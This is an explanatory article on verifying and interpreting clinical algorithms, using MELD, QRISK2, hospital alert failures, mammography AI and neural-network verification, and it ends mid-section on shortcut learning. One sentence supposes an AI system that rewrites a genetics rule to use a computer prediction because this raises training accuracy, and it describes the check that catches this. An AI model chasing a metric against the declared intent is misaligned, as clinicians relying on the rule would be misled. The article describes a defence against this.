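# Transparency requirements for clinical algorithms: what engineers can verify and what clinicians can interpret

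## What is a clinical algorithm, and what does it mean for one to be transparent?

A clinical algorithm is any explicit procedure that turns information about a patient into an output used in care. It may be a sum that a nurse does on paper or a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. Its output may be a diagnosis, a risk estimate, a place in a queue or a paragraph of advice. Calls for transparency combine the demand that engineers can test whether the algorithm does what its makers claim with the demand that clinicians can understand a recommendation well enough to accept or reject it.

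The simplest clinical algorithms are formulas, such as the one for mean arterial pressure, which adds one third of the upper blood pressure reading to two thirds of the lower. Bedside scores add up points. The Child–Turcotte–Pugh score, for instance, grades liver disease by giving one to three points for each of five findings. Regression models replace whole-number points with weights that statisticians estimate from patient records. Tree ensembles combine the answers of many small flow charts, often hundreds. Image networks work from the pixels of a scan or a tissue slide. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) names two with regulatory approval for detecting cancer, Paige Prostate and Ibex Galen. The newest clinical algorithms are language models, which produce text in reply to text. In November 2025, the US Food and Drug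 Administration (FDA) gave its advisers a briefing paper on one use of them, chatbot-like products for mental health (*Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, 2025).

*The Three Ghosts of Medical AI* (Quinn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) traces medical software back to programs such as MYCIN in the early 1970s, for which specialists wrote out their knowledge as if-then rules. A user could follow the chain of rules to the conclusion. These programs could not handle sufficiently complex problems, and developers largely replaced them with machine learning, which fits a function directly to data. Performance improved, but users could no longer trace the reasoning this way.

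### One score, worked by hand

The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD, sits near the simple end of the range and still raises most of the questions that a neural network does. It takes three blood tests. Creatinine rises when the kidneys fail, bilirubin is a pigment that a sick liver does not clear, and the international normalized ratio (INR) measures how slowly the blood clots. The original formula is

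MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 × ln(INR) + 6.43

where ln is the natural logarithm and the first two tests are in milligrams per decilitre. A patient with creatinine 2, bilirubin 3 and INR 1.5 gets 6.63 + 4.15 + 4.54 + 6.43, or about 22.

In 2002 the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which ran the American transplant waiting list, began to rank patients by MELD score. The previous system sorted nearly 20,000 people with cirrhosis into three broad categories, so waiting time largely decided who got a liver (Kamath and Kim, 2007, *The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD)*). Newer versions have since replaced the original formula. MELD-Na added blood sodium in 2016, and MELD 3.0, developed in 2021, added albumin (a blood protein) and the patient's sex (Katayama, Abuelkasem and Wang, 2026, *Comparison of Postoperative MELD‐Based Scores in Predicting Mortality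 After Liver Transplantation*).

Someone who doubts the figure of 22 might doubt that the computer did the sum correctly, that the score predicts death, or that these terms should have these weights.

### Was the sum computed correctly?

Verification is checking that a system was built to its specification. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation*, the agency's long-standing guidance for makers of medical software, describes it as a search for "consistency, completeness, and correctness" during development and lists testing as one of several verification activities.

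Even a one-line formula leaves room for error. Some printed versions of MELD say "log" without giving the base, and a programmer who assumes base 10 will give the patient in the worked example a score of 13. Units can also cause errors. A European laboratory would report the same patient's creatinine as 177 micromoles per litre. Without a cap on creatinine, entering that number unconverted would give a score of about 65, which somebody would notice. The transplant rules cap creatinine at 4 mg/dL, so the program instead gives 28, a believable score that would move the patient up the list. The rules also raise any test value below 1 to 1, to prevent negative scores. D'Amico, Maruzzelli and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of the model for end-stage liver disease score for mortality prediction*, used a version without that minimum and recorded scores as low as −9.2.

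An engineer can catch all of this with the specification and a few test cases, without involving patients or knowing anything about the liver.

### Does the score predict death?

A program can be free of bugs and still compute a useless number. Validation checks that a system does its intended job for its intended patients. In the FDA's wording, the evidence must show that specifications "conform to user needs and intended uses". Innani and colleagues point out that laboratories, regulators and machine-learning researchers use "validation" to mean substantially different things. Statisticians use "external validation" to mean testing a model on patients from places or periods that did not supply its development data.

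The usual measures are easiest to understand with a small example. The eight patients below are invented, and patient D has the score calculated above. Two hypothetical risk models each convert the patients' scores into percentages.

| Patient | Score | Risk of death, model 1 | Risk of death, model 2 | Died within 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 80% | 40% | yes |
| B | 28 | 65% | 32% | yes |
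| C | 25 | 50% | 25% | no |
| D | 22 | 40% | 20% | yes |
| E | 18 | 25% | 13% | no |
| F | 15 | 20% | 10% | no |
| G | 12 | 12% | 6% | no |
| H | 9 | 8% | 4% | no |

Suppose a hospital raises an alarm at any score of 20 or more. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome who trigger the alarm, here three of three. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome who do not trigger it, here four of five, because C triggers it and survives. Raising the threshold to 26 avoids the false alarm for C but misses D, so specificity rises to five of five and sensitivity drops to two of three.

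The AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. The table contains 15 such pairs, and the score orders all but one of them correctly (D against C), so the AUC is 14/15, or 0.93. Random guessing would give 0.5. For a yes-or-no outcome, the AUC equals the concordance statistic, or c-statistic, that papers on MELD report. Kamath and Kim treat 0.7 as reasonably useful and values above 0.8 as strong support for a model.

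Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The risks in model 1 add up to three deaths, and three patients died. Those in model 2 add up to one and a half. Both models put the patients in the same order, so they share the AUC of 0.93, and no test of ranking will reveal that model 2 halves everyone's danger. (Eight patients are far too few to judge calibration in practice. Analysts compare predicted and observed rates in bands of many patients.)

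There was good early evidence that MELD could rank patients by their risk of death. *A model to predict survival in patients with end-stage liver disease* (2001) tested it on four groups of patients other than the one used to set its weights, and found c-statistics from 0.78 to 0.87 for death within three months. In *Model for end-stage liver disease (MELD) and allocation of donor livers*, Wiesner, Edwards and colleagues (2003) scored 3,437 people joining the American waiting list. Three-month mortality rose from 1.9% among those scoring below 9 to 71.3% among those scoring 40 or above. MELD's AUC was 0.83, compared with 0.76 for the older Child–Turcotte–Pugh score.

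D'Amico and colleagues applied three versions of MELD to two groups of Italian patients and found c-statistics between 0.65 and 0.76, but calibration was poor, with predicted risks that were often badly wrong. One group had undergone the same operation as the patients from whom the weights came, a shunt through the liver known as TIPS. Within three months, 30% of the original group had died, compared with 7.4% of the Italian group, who were treated after years of changing patient selection and better stents. A patient's predicted survival is S₀ raised to the power exp(R − R₀), where R is the patient's score on MELD's original small scale, R₀ is the average patient's score and S₀ is the average patient's chance of surviving. If alcohol caused the cirrhosis of the patient in the worked example, R is 1.53. With the same three blood test results, the original group's averages (S₀ = 0.707, R₀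 = 1.127) give a 41% risk of death within three months of the operation, and the Italian group's averages (0.926 and 0.861) give 14%.

Whether this counts against MELD depends on what one claims it can do. Managing a waiting list requires only the order of the patients, but a patient deciding whether to have the shunt needs to know the percentage.

### Why do these terms carry these weights?

An algorithm is interpretable when its intended user can understand how an output came about well enough to judge it. On the surface, MELD meets this standard well. The worked patient's score of 22 is the sum of four visible parts, and a reader with a calculator can see that doubling creatinine adds 6.6 points while doubling bilirubin adds 2.6. A model is inherently interpretable when it is simple enough for people to read its whole calculation. An explanation, as the term is commonly used in this field,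 is something supplied in addition to the output, such as a heat map showing which part of a tissue slide counted most. An explanation that a separate method produces after the fact is called post hoc, and its faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what the model actually computed. MELD's formula is the computation itself, so it cannot misrepresent how the score is produced.

A reader can see every weight in a formula without knowing where the weights came from. In *Algorithmic Interpretability*, a teaching page for medical readers, Yao, Chae and Yatskar (2025) print the MELD formula and ask whether it is still interpretable, given that nothing in it explains the decimals or the logarithms. The decimals come from a Cox regression, which estimates how strongly each measurement raises the rate of death. Statisticians fitted it to data from 231 TIPS patients, and later users of the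 formula multiplied the coefficients by ten. The original model also included a term for the cause of the cirrhosis, with a coefficient of 0.643. Kamath and Kim report that the developers removed this term because cause mattered less in other patients and assigning it took subjective judgement. The 6.43 at the end of the formula is left over from that term, and it doesn't affect how patients rank because it is added to every score.

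Other parts come from committee decisions. Kamath and Kim call the floor of 1 and the creatinine cap of 4 "empirical rather than based on validated studies", and link the high cap to a rise in combined liver and kidney transplants.

The weight on creatinine turned out to matter most. Muscle produces creatinine, so a person with little muscle can have failing kidneys and a normal creatinine result. Women on the list tend to have less muscle than men. The score therefore often understated women's risk of death, and the disparity had existed since the original score came into use, according to *Improving Liver Allocation* from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the American rules. MELD 3.0, in force since July 2023, gives women 1.33 extra points, changes the other weights and lowers the creatinine cap to 3. With normal sodium and albumin, the patient in the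 worked example now scores 22 as a man and 24 as a woman.

This repair barely changed the usual measure of accuracy. The 2026 review *From MASLD to MELD 3.0* gives a concordance of 0.869 for the new score and 0.862 for MELD-Na. But the share of transplants going to women rose from 37.0% in the year before the change to 41.7% in the year after, the magazine Hep reported, though the supply of livers was also growing. The formula had been public for about twenty years, and its overall accuracy was respectable. To find the fault, someone had to compare outcomes by sex and then know enough physiology to suspect creatinine.

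### Three ways to be opaque

A black box is a model that people cannot follow from input to output. *Black box medicine and transparency* (Ordish and Hall, 2020) follows the scholar Jenna Burrell in dividing the possible causes into secrecy, the reader's lack of training, and the nature of the model.

If a company built MELD into a hospital's record system and refused to publish the weights, the opacity would come only from secrecy, and publishing the weights would remove it. Most patients cannot understand even the published formula, because they do not know what a logarithm or an INR is. They need teaching, a plainer presentation, or a doctor who can explain it, rather than more disclosure. A deep network that predicts cancer from genetic data poses a different problem. As Yao and colleagues observe, its equation can be written out just as MELD's can, only at enormous length, and an expert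 who had all of it would still not see why one patient was rated high risk. The remedies there are a simpler model, a post hoc explanation, or testing that does not depend on understanding how the model works.

These boundaries are less firm than they sound. Some experts at a roundtable convened by Ordish and Hall disliked the term "black box" because, in their view, every model is interpretable in principle to a person with enough expertise and information. Even a short formula can mislead. In a model of house prices that includes floor area, the number of rooms may get a negative weight. This does not mean that extra rooms generally lower a house's price, because each weight applies only when the other terms are held fixed.

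### Who is asking?

Transparency depends on the reader, partly because readers have different training, and a document that satisfies one can be useless to another. Engineers want specifications, code and data to test against. Clinicians want to know what drove the result for the patient in front of them, and some also want to know how the model calculates it. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) cites an intensive-care clinician, interviewed in earlier research, who "would want to know the equation to know what the weights are". Hospital governance teams decide whether to buy a system and when to switch it off, so they need to know how it has performed on patients like their own. Regulators need evidence for the maker's claims. Patients may care most about a value judgement hidden in a recommendation. Quinn and colleagues give the example of a model that favours the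 chemotherapy with the longest survival for a patient who would put quality of life first.

### Evaluable and interpretable

An algorithm can meet the engineer's demand without meeting the clinician's at all. An algorithm is evaluable when an engineer with stated access (to documents, queries, code, weights or data) can test whether it does what its makers claim. A sealed image network that finds cancer in tissue slides can be evaluable but not interpretable. A hospital can run it on a thousand slides that its pathologists have already diagnosed and count the misses and false alarms, even if nobody there knows how it works.

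Suppose a committee of toxicologists draws up a one-page card for a very rare poisoning. It assigns two points for confusion and one for a slow pulse, and recommends the antidote at three points. The card is interpretable because any doctor can follow it and question it at the bedside. But if the hospital sees one case every few years and no registry collects the outcomes, the card is not yet evaluable, because no engineer can find out whether three points is the right threshold for giving the antidote.

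The definition specifies "stated access" because what an engineer can verify depends on it. An engineer who has only the published MELD formula can only check the arithmetic. With the waiting-list records as well, the engineer can test whether the score predicts death and for which patients it predicts poorly.

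## What can an engineer verify about a clinical algorithm?

Ordinary code is the easiest case because its requirements can be written down. A requirement for a MELD calculator might be "raise any creatinine value below 1 to 1 before taking the logarithm". In code review, a second programmer checks the code against that requirement. A unit test runs one small piece of the program on an input with a known answer. For example, a creatinine of 0.6 should contribute zero points, because it is raised to 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero. A regression test is an existing test that engineers rerun after every change to check that the change hasn't broken another part of the program. Traceability means keeping a record that links each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. An auditor can use this record to see whether any given requirement has a test and whether the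 code passed it.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set out this way of working for medical products in its standard IEC 62304, *Medical device software* (2006, amended 2015). Makers use it to trace requirements to tests and to the controls on each risk, according to iTeh's catalogue entry, *Medical device software*. The work required depends on how much harm a failure could do, and MathWorks' *IEC 62304*, a software vendor's guide, describes the classes. If a failure cannot injure anyone (class A), the maker must still plan the development, analyse the requirements, test the whole system and control its release. If a non-serious injury is possible (class B), the maker must also design the architecture, verify the separate units and test how they fit together. If a failure could kill or seriously injure someone (class C), the maker must also produce a detailed design.

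The standard does not cover validation, even for a device that consists entirely of software. IEC also wrote it before machine learning became common in medical devices. A draft second edition adds a development life cycle for AI, according to NSF's *IEC 62304 draft of the 2nd edition*. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, reported in July 2026 that the working group had to work through almost 1,500 comments on the first committee draft, and that the new edition might not appear until 2029.

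### Readable rules that went wrong

QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. In 2016, English guidance recommended offering statins to people whose risk exceeded 10% if lifestyle changes did not work or were unsuitable. Many general practitioners ran the formula inside TPP's patient record system, SystmOne, which could fill in the inputs from a patient's record. In April 2016 TPP found that some of the scores were wrong.

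The fault was in how diagnosis codes passed from GP records to the QRISK2 formula. QRISK2 used a coding system called Read 2 and SystmOne used another, CTV3, so the calculator depended on a table that translated between them. According to TPP, some codes were missing from the tool from the start and the translation table contained errors (Digital Health, *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected*, 2016). If such a table lacks one of the codes for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that makes strokes more likely, the calculator treats a patient with that code as free of the condition, and the score comes out too low.

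NHS England told practices in a letter, available in Pulse's *In full*, that scores going back to 2009 might have been inaccurate. Doctors who cleared the form and typed in the details themselves got an unaffected score, as did anyone who used QRISK2 online. A simple test could therefore have exposed the fault years earlier by comparing the score calculated from the record with one calculated from details entered by hand, provided the tester used patients with the affected codes. GP leaders told Pulse that pop-up messages had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months before TPP disabled the tool.

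TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. MHRA (2016), the statement from the British medicines and devices regulator, called the overall risk low, and the average error seems to have been small. But a small error matters to a patient near the threshold. Someone with a true risk of 10.5% and a displayed score of 9.5% might never have discussed statins with a doctor.

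American hospitals have had similar trouble with alerts, the messages that a record system shows when a patient's data match a rule. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One rule recommended a yearly thyroid test for patients who had taken amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid, for at least a year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code and still triggered alerts, so the total fell slowly as new patients replaced them. One of the researchers noticed the problem in February 2013, when the alert failed to appear during a demonstration. By then, an estimated 9,774 alerts had failed to appear.

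The team then plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had malfunctioned for 850 days. Someone, apparently by accident, had added conditions on the patient's sex and smoking status without specifying the values to match, so the rule could never be true. The hospital's change log had no entry for this, and the team had to restore old backup tapes to see what had happened. Nobody ran regression tests on rules that were not supposed to have changed.

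Mistaken alerts are much easier to notice than missing ones. After a software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with reminders to order mammograms and Pap smears, and users complained at once. The researchers also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, and 27 reported at least one malfunction. That sample was small and unrepresentative, but Wright, Ai and colleagues later found the same patterns recurring across organisations and record systems (*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, 2018).

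Several organisations built an alert that suggested a beta-blocker for patients with coronary artery disease who were not taking one. The advice is sound, but the alert used a list of beta-blockers that included timolol eye drops, a glaucoma treatment, so it never appeared for heart patients who used the drops and took no other beta-blocker. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine failures of this general kind, in rules that a clinician would usually have approved on reading them. One failure was discovered when an author saw a Facebook advertisement for a new nasal spray, wondered whether his hospital's list of stop-smoking drugs now included it, and found that it did.

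### Checking what evidence a rule uses

Engineers have long been able to use software to check that a rule is well formed and that a value meant to be a number is one. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) proposes automatically checking whether a rule uses a suitable kind of evidence. Its example is the software that geneticists use to search a patient's genome for variants that might cause disease.

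The system labels each of its more than 100 data items by purpose, field of knowledge, biological scale and the method that produced it. Whoever writes a rule declares which kinds of evidence it should rest on, and a program compares the declaration with the labels before the rule runs. For example, the declaration for a rule that discards variants found in more than 1% of people lists population genetics at the scale of a single variant. The frequency used in the rule has those labels, so the rule passes. Another rule is declared as using human genetics at the scale of a variant, but it tests pLI, a measure of how poorly a whole gene tolerates damage, which comes from population data. The program rejects the rule and reports the mismatches in field and scale. It applies the same check to rules that an AI system has written or revised. If the AI system replaces evidence from patients with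 a computer prediction because this improves accuracy on its training data, the rule fails the check until someone changes the declaration.

The formal condition is quite weak. A rule is valid if, for every declared label, at least one variable in the rule has that label. Adding a variable therefore never makes a valid rule fail, so the check would not have caught the stray conditions on sex and smoking in the Boston lead rule. Bouzinier and colleagues made the condition lenient because real rules often mix types of evidence. They have not yet implemented constraints that forbid a variable, such as a ban on using a patient's insurance status. They also state that the check does not establish clinical correctness, because a rule with the wrong threshold can still pass.

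The labels depend on expert judgement. The paper's examples label the same population frequency as experimental evidence in one place and as statistical evidence in another. The software is good at keeping records. On a public dataset, one protocol narrowed 5,628,753 variants to 55, and an auditor can see which of its 21 steps kept or excluded any variant. Bouzinier and colleagues call the work a proof of concept, and no trial has yet measured whether such checks reduce errors.

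### When nobody can write the specification

All the checks so far compare an algorithm with something a person wrote down. Engineers use a network to look for cancer in mammograms because they cannot write down which pixels should lead to which answer, so they have no such text to check the network against. Even if the code that loads the images, adjusts the weights and saves the result is perfect, the network can still be poor at finding cancer.

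Developers train a neural network on images with labels such as "cancer" or "no cancer", adjusting its weights until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. The network also learns mistakes in the labels. Some labels are more reliable than others, because they may come from a biopsy, years of follow-up or the opinion of a doctor, who may have missed the tumour.

Engineers can still write requirements for everything around the network. For instance, the software should reject a picture of a knee, and its output should be a number between 0 and 1. Engineers can also require a level of performance, such as detecting at least 90% of cancers. A single wrong answer proves there is a bug in ordinary code, but this requirement applies to a population of patients, so one missed cancer does not violate it. Engineers have to count errors over many cases, and how well they can do this depends on the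 access the maker allows.

### What each level of access allows

| Access | What an engineer can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Whether the maker's claims hang together, and whether the test patients resembled local ones | Whether the documents are accurate |
| Queries: sending in cases and receiving outputs | Error rates on the engineer's own cases, and how outputs respond to altered inputs | Whether those cases were also in the training data, and whether the model will stay the same |
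| Weights: a copy of the trained model | All of the above on a fixed version, plus direct searches for inputs that change the answer and, for some networks, formal proofs | How the weights came about |
| Code for training and processing | Whether the preparation of the data and the separation of test patients follow the published method | Whether the data are as described |
| Training data | Which patients are missing, how good the labels are, and whether any patients also appear in the test set | How the model performs elsewhere |

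An engineer can reject a product from its documentation alone, for example if its makers tested it only on adults and the hospital treats children. Innani and colleagues define transparency as enough disclosure to scrutinise, reproduce, monitor and govern a system, and their examples include how images are prepared, how the system performs in subgroups and the known ways it fails. US and European law determine some of what makers must disclose. For training data, IEC issued PAS 63621 in 2026, a specification on managing data for AI-enabled devices that covers data quality and traceability, according to iTeh's *New Healthcare Technology Standards Advance Medical Device Quality and Safety* (2026).

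Different kinds of access let an engineer verify different things. Training code without patient data reveals little about whether a model will work at a particular hospital. An engineer who can only query the model can still learn a good deal about that by testing it on a thousand well-labelled local cases, provided the supplier does not replace the model soon afterwards. With both the training code and the training data, an engineer can retrain the model and check whether it reproduces the published result.

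### The dispute over Google's breast-screening paper

Scientists argued over this question in 2020. That January, McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, a team led by Google researchers, published *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* in *Nature*. They ran their system on old mammograms from 25,856 British and 3,097 American women and compared its decisions with those of the original readers. The system's false alarm rate was lower than the readers' by 1.2 percentage points in the British data and 5.7 in the American data, and its rate of missed cancers was lower by 2.7 and 9.4 points, respectively. The team did not release its code, which it said depended too heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware, but maintained that the written methods were detailed enough for others to replicate the work.

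Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues disagreed in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, which Nature published that October. They complained that outsiders could not check the results, though they did not show that any were wrong. The description left out settings that a second team would need, such as details of how fast the weights changed during training, and different settings can produce a noticeably different model. They asked for the code and the trained model. If the images could not be public, they wanted at least a way for qualified independent investigators to examine the data and verify the analysis.

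McKinney and colleagues published further technical details alongside a reply but still declined to release the model. They argued that unrestricted access to a medical system outside regulatory oversight could put patients and developers at risk, and that questions of liability remained unsettled. Weights can also leak information about the people in the training data, and companies need to recover the cost of development. Other researchers could apply for access to the British images, but the American ones were not publicly available.

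The extra details addressed part of the complaint, since another team could now build its own version more faithfully. But that version would be a different model, so its results would not confirm the numbers in the paper. The reasons in the reply are fairly strong against releasing the weights publicly, but weaker against letting a few independent investigators run the system under contract. Those investigators could have tested whether it detected cancers by querying it with a new set of mammograms with known outcomes, without any of Google's code.

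### Testing on patients the model has not seen

A model can memorise its training cases, so developers test it on patients they set aside before training, a method called held-out testing. All of a patient's data has to stay in the same set. If images of a woman's left breast are in the training set and images of her right breast are in the test set, the network may recognise the woman or her scanner instead of the disease. Developers can also spoil the test by using it repeatedly. If a team tests fifty versions and reports the one with the best score, that score partly reflects luck.

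Held-out patients usually come from the same hospitals and years as the training patients, so a good result on them is little evidence of how the algorithm will perform elsewhere. External validation is a harder test because it uses patients from other places. MELD ranked patients noticeably less well in the later Italian groups than in the early studies. McKinney and colleagues trained a version of their system on British mammograms alone and tested it on American ones, where it still produced fewer false positives and false negatives than the original readers.

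An external test can also show that technically correct output is not always useful. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* describes a program that checks prescriptions and alerts pharmacists to problems. In the internal validation at one hospital, all 88 alerts were technically correct, and reviewers considered 76 of them clinically useful. At a second hospital, 309 of 310 alerts were technically correct, so an engineer verifying only the software would have passed it there too, but only 82 alerts were useful.

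Subgroup testing repeats the measurements separately for each sex, age band, ethnic group or make of scanner. Average accuracy can hide poor performance in one group. MELD, for example, had respectable overall accuracy but underestimated women's risk. However, subgroup testing covers only the groups someone chooses to test, and the records may not include the characteristic that matters. A model can also pass all of these tests by relying on shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer without being a medical reason for it, if those features also predict the answer in the test data.

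There is no single passing score for a model. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) scored eight models that work on tables of patient data, using measurable criteria such as performance on new datasets, privacy and fairness between subgroups. The models ranked differently for iron-deficiency screening than for predicting heart failure because the two uses call for different priorities.

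### How much can a test set prove?

Suppose a hospital runs a network on mammograms from 100 women known to have cancer, and it detects 90. The measured sensitivity is 90%, but another 100 women would probably have given a slightly different number. To find the plausible range, take any possible true sensitivity p and ask whether a result of 90% would be surprising if p were correct. Results from samples of 100 scatter around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/100), and about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard deviations. So the 95% interval contains every p for which

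|0.90 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/100)

At p = 0.83 the difference is 0.07, which is less than the right-hand side of 0.074, so 83% is still plausible. At p = 0.82 the difference is 0.08, which is more than the right-hand side of 0.075, so 82% is not. The upper end of the plausible range is a little over 94%. The hospital therefore can't tell from this test whether the network misses as few as one cancer in 17 or as many as one in 6.

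The uncertainty is greater for a subgroup. If 10 of the 100 women belong to an ethnic minority and the network detects 9 of their cancers, the measured sensitivity is again 90%, but the same calculation gives an interval from about 60% to 98%. The hospital has learned almost nothing about whether the network works equally well for these women. Collecting more cases is slow when the disease is rare. If 7 in 1,000 women who attend screening have cancer, the hospital has to screen about 14,000 women to find 100 cancers.

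Even a perfect test score cannot rule out a low error rate. Suppose a program that calculates drug doses makes no dangerous errors in 300 test cases. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean results in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the test therefore cannot rule out an error rate just under 1%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/n after n cases without an error. To show that dangerous errors occur less than once in 10,000 cases, the hospital would need about 30,000 cases without one.

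Both calculations assume that the test cases are a random sample of the patients the algorithm will be used on. If the cases come from a hospital whose patients are different, collecting more cases there won't correct the bias.

### Stress tests and metamorphic tests

Random samples seldom include rare operating conditions, so engineers also create them. A stress test might blur the images, remove a blood test from the record or use only scans from the oldest machine. Engineers use these tests to find out where performance breaks down and whether the system gives any warning when it does.

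A metamorphic test checks a relation between two outputs, so unlike a stress test, it does not require the right answer for each case. An engineer may not know whether a mammogram shows cancer, but can be confident that making the image very slightly brighter should not change the result. Converting a creatinine value from milligrams per decilitre to micromoles per litre, and labelling it correctly, should leave a risk score unchanged. A metamorphic test could have exposed the QRISK2 fault by checking that the score from the record equalled the score from the same details typed in by hand. An engineer with only query access can easily run thousands of these tests.

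The relation being tested has to be medically correct. Mirroring a photograph of a mole should not change the diagnosis, but mirroring a chest X-ray makes the heart appear on the other side of the body. That is a real though rare condition, so a model that changes its answer may be correct. A model can also satisfy every relation and still be useless, for example by giving every patient the same answer.

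### What formal verification can prove

Testing covers the inputs that somebody tried. Formal verification uses mathematics to cover every input in a defined range. For neural networks, the property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness. For a network f, an input x and a distance ε, it states:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x)

This means that every input within distance ε of x gets the same class as x. For an image, the distance is often the largest change in any one pixel.

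A toy model shows how an engineer can prove that small changes in measurements won't change a result. The model takes two measurements, a and b, and flags a patient when the score 2a − b is above zero. A patient with a = 1 and b = 1 scores 1 and is flagged. If each measurement can vary by up to 0.3, the lowest possible score is 0.1, when a = 0.7 and b = 1.3. Because this is still above zero, one calculation proves that the model flags the patient for the infinitely many inputs in that range. If each measurement can vary by up to 0.4, the score can fall to −0.2, when a = 0.6 and b = 1.4, and the patient is no longer flagged.

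Real networks are harder to verify because they contain units that switch between two states. The common type, called a ReLU unit, passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Fifty of these units can have up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of states, more than a quadrillion, and a standard image network has millions of units. Good tools rule out most combinations without examining them one by one. However, *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) states that for some families of networks, the worst-case running time of any complete verifier (one that always settles whether the property holds) grows exponentially with the number of units.

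Verification methods that scale to larger networks are incomplete, meaning that they may fail to certify a network that is in fact robust. They replace exact values with ranges that are easier to calculate, and these ranges can be too wide. For example, if a method records only that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts that quantity from itself, the method reports a range from −1 to 1, even though the result is always 0. Searching for a small change that alters the network's output and finding none also does not prove that no such change exists.

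Researchers measure progress in neural network verification at a yearly competition. In 2025, eight teams ran their tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, using cloud computers of equal cost (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition again compared tools on scalability and speed (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Network size is still the main obstacle, and a proof for one benchmark network does not apply to a hospital's much larger one.

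Proving local robustness would not establish medical correctness, even with unlimited computing power, because the property only compares the network's outputs with each other. If the network wrongly classifies x as healthy, local robustness guarantees the same mistake on every image within ε of x. A program that answers "no cancer" to every mammogram is locally robust for every x and every ε. Too much robustness can also be harmful, because a network that ignores small changes could miss an early tumour that appears only as bright specks in a few pixels.

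An engineer can prove that an algorithm meets a medical requirement when someone states that requirement precisely. For example, doctors would want a higher bilirubin never to lower a patient's MELD score. An engineer can prove this in one line for the original MELD formula, because the coefficient of bilirubin is positive and a logarithm never falls as its input rises. Nobody has expressed "the network recognises cancer" as a formula, so an engineer can't prove it.

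### Monitoring after deployment

A test result describes an algorithm's performance on patients from a certain period. Patients, scanners, laboratory methods and recording habits all change, and this distribution shift can lower performance even when the algorithm stays the same. Regression tests on a fixed set of old cases will therefore not reveal the drop.

A model's alarms can become less reliable even when the only thing that changes is how common the disease is. Suppose a model detects 90% of cases and correctly clears 90% of healthy people. In a clinic where 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, it raises 90 true alarms and 90 false ones, so half of its alarms are right. In a screening programme where 10 of every 1,000 people have it, the model raises 9 true alarms and 99 false ones, so only 8% are right. Its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places, but doctors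 in the screening programme will soon learn to ignore the alarms.

Inputs and outputs are the quickest things to monitor because engineers don't have to wait for outcomes. They can track the average age of patients, the share of missing values and the number of alerts per day, and investigate when one of them changes suddenly. Wright and colleagues found the silent lead alert in Boston by looking at a graph of this kind of data. But watching for sudden changes can miss a gradual one, such as the three-year decline in the number of amiodarone alerts.

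Monitoring accuracy directly takes longer. If a network's sensitivity drops from 90% to 80% at a hospital that sees 25 cancers in three months, it will miss about five of them. But a network with 90% sensitivity would also miss five or more about one time in ten, so after three months the hospital cannot be sure that sensitivity has dropped. Treatment can also make a successful alarm look like a false one. If an alarm leads doctors to treat a patient who then survives, the record shows a prediction of death that did not come true.

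Readable rules need monitoring as much as neural networks do. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. One alert warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match the recorded infection. In April 2023, staff began dismissing it much more often, mostly at one site. A technical group found no logical errors in the alert and no changes to it during the study. Interviews with the staff who worked with it revealed several causes. One was a change outside the software, as the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19 around the time of the spike.

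## How can a model score well for the wrong reasons?

A model can score well on a test by matching the recorded answers, even if it relied on a shortcut or the records measured the wrong thing. Since the 1990s, researchers have found this problem in several clinical algorithms, using methods that varied from case to case.

### Asthma as a sign of safety

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as MELD does.

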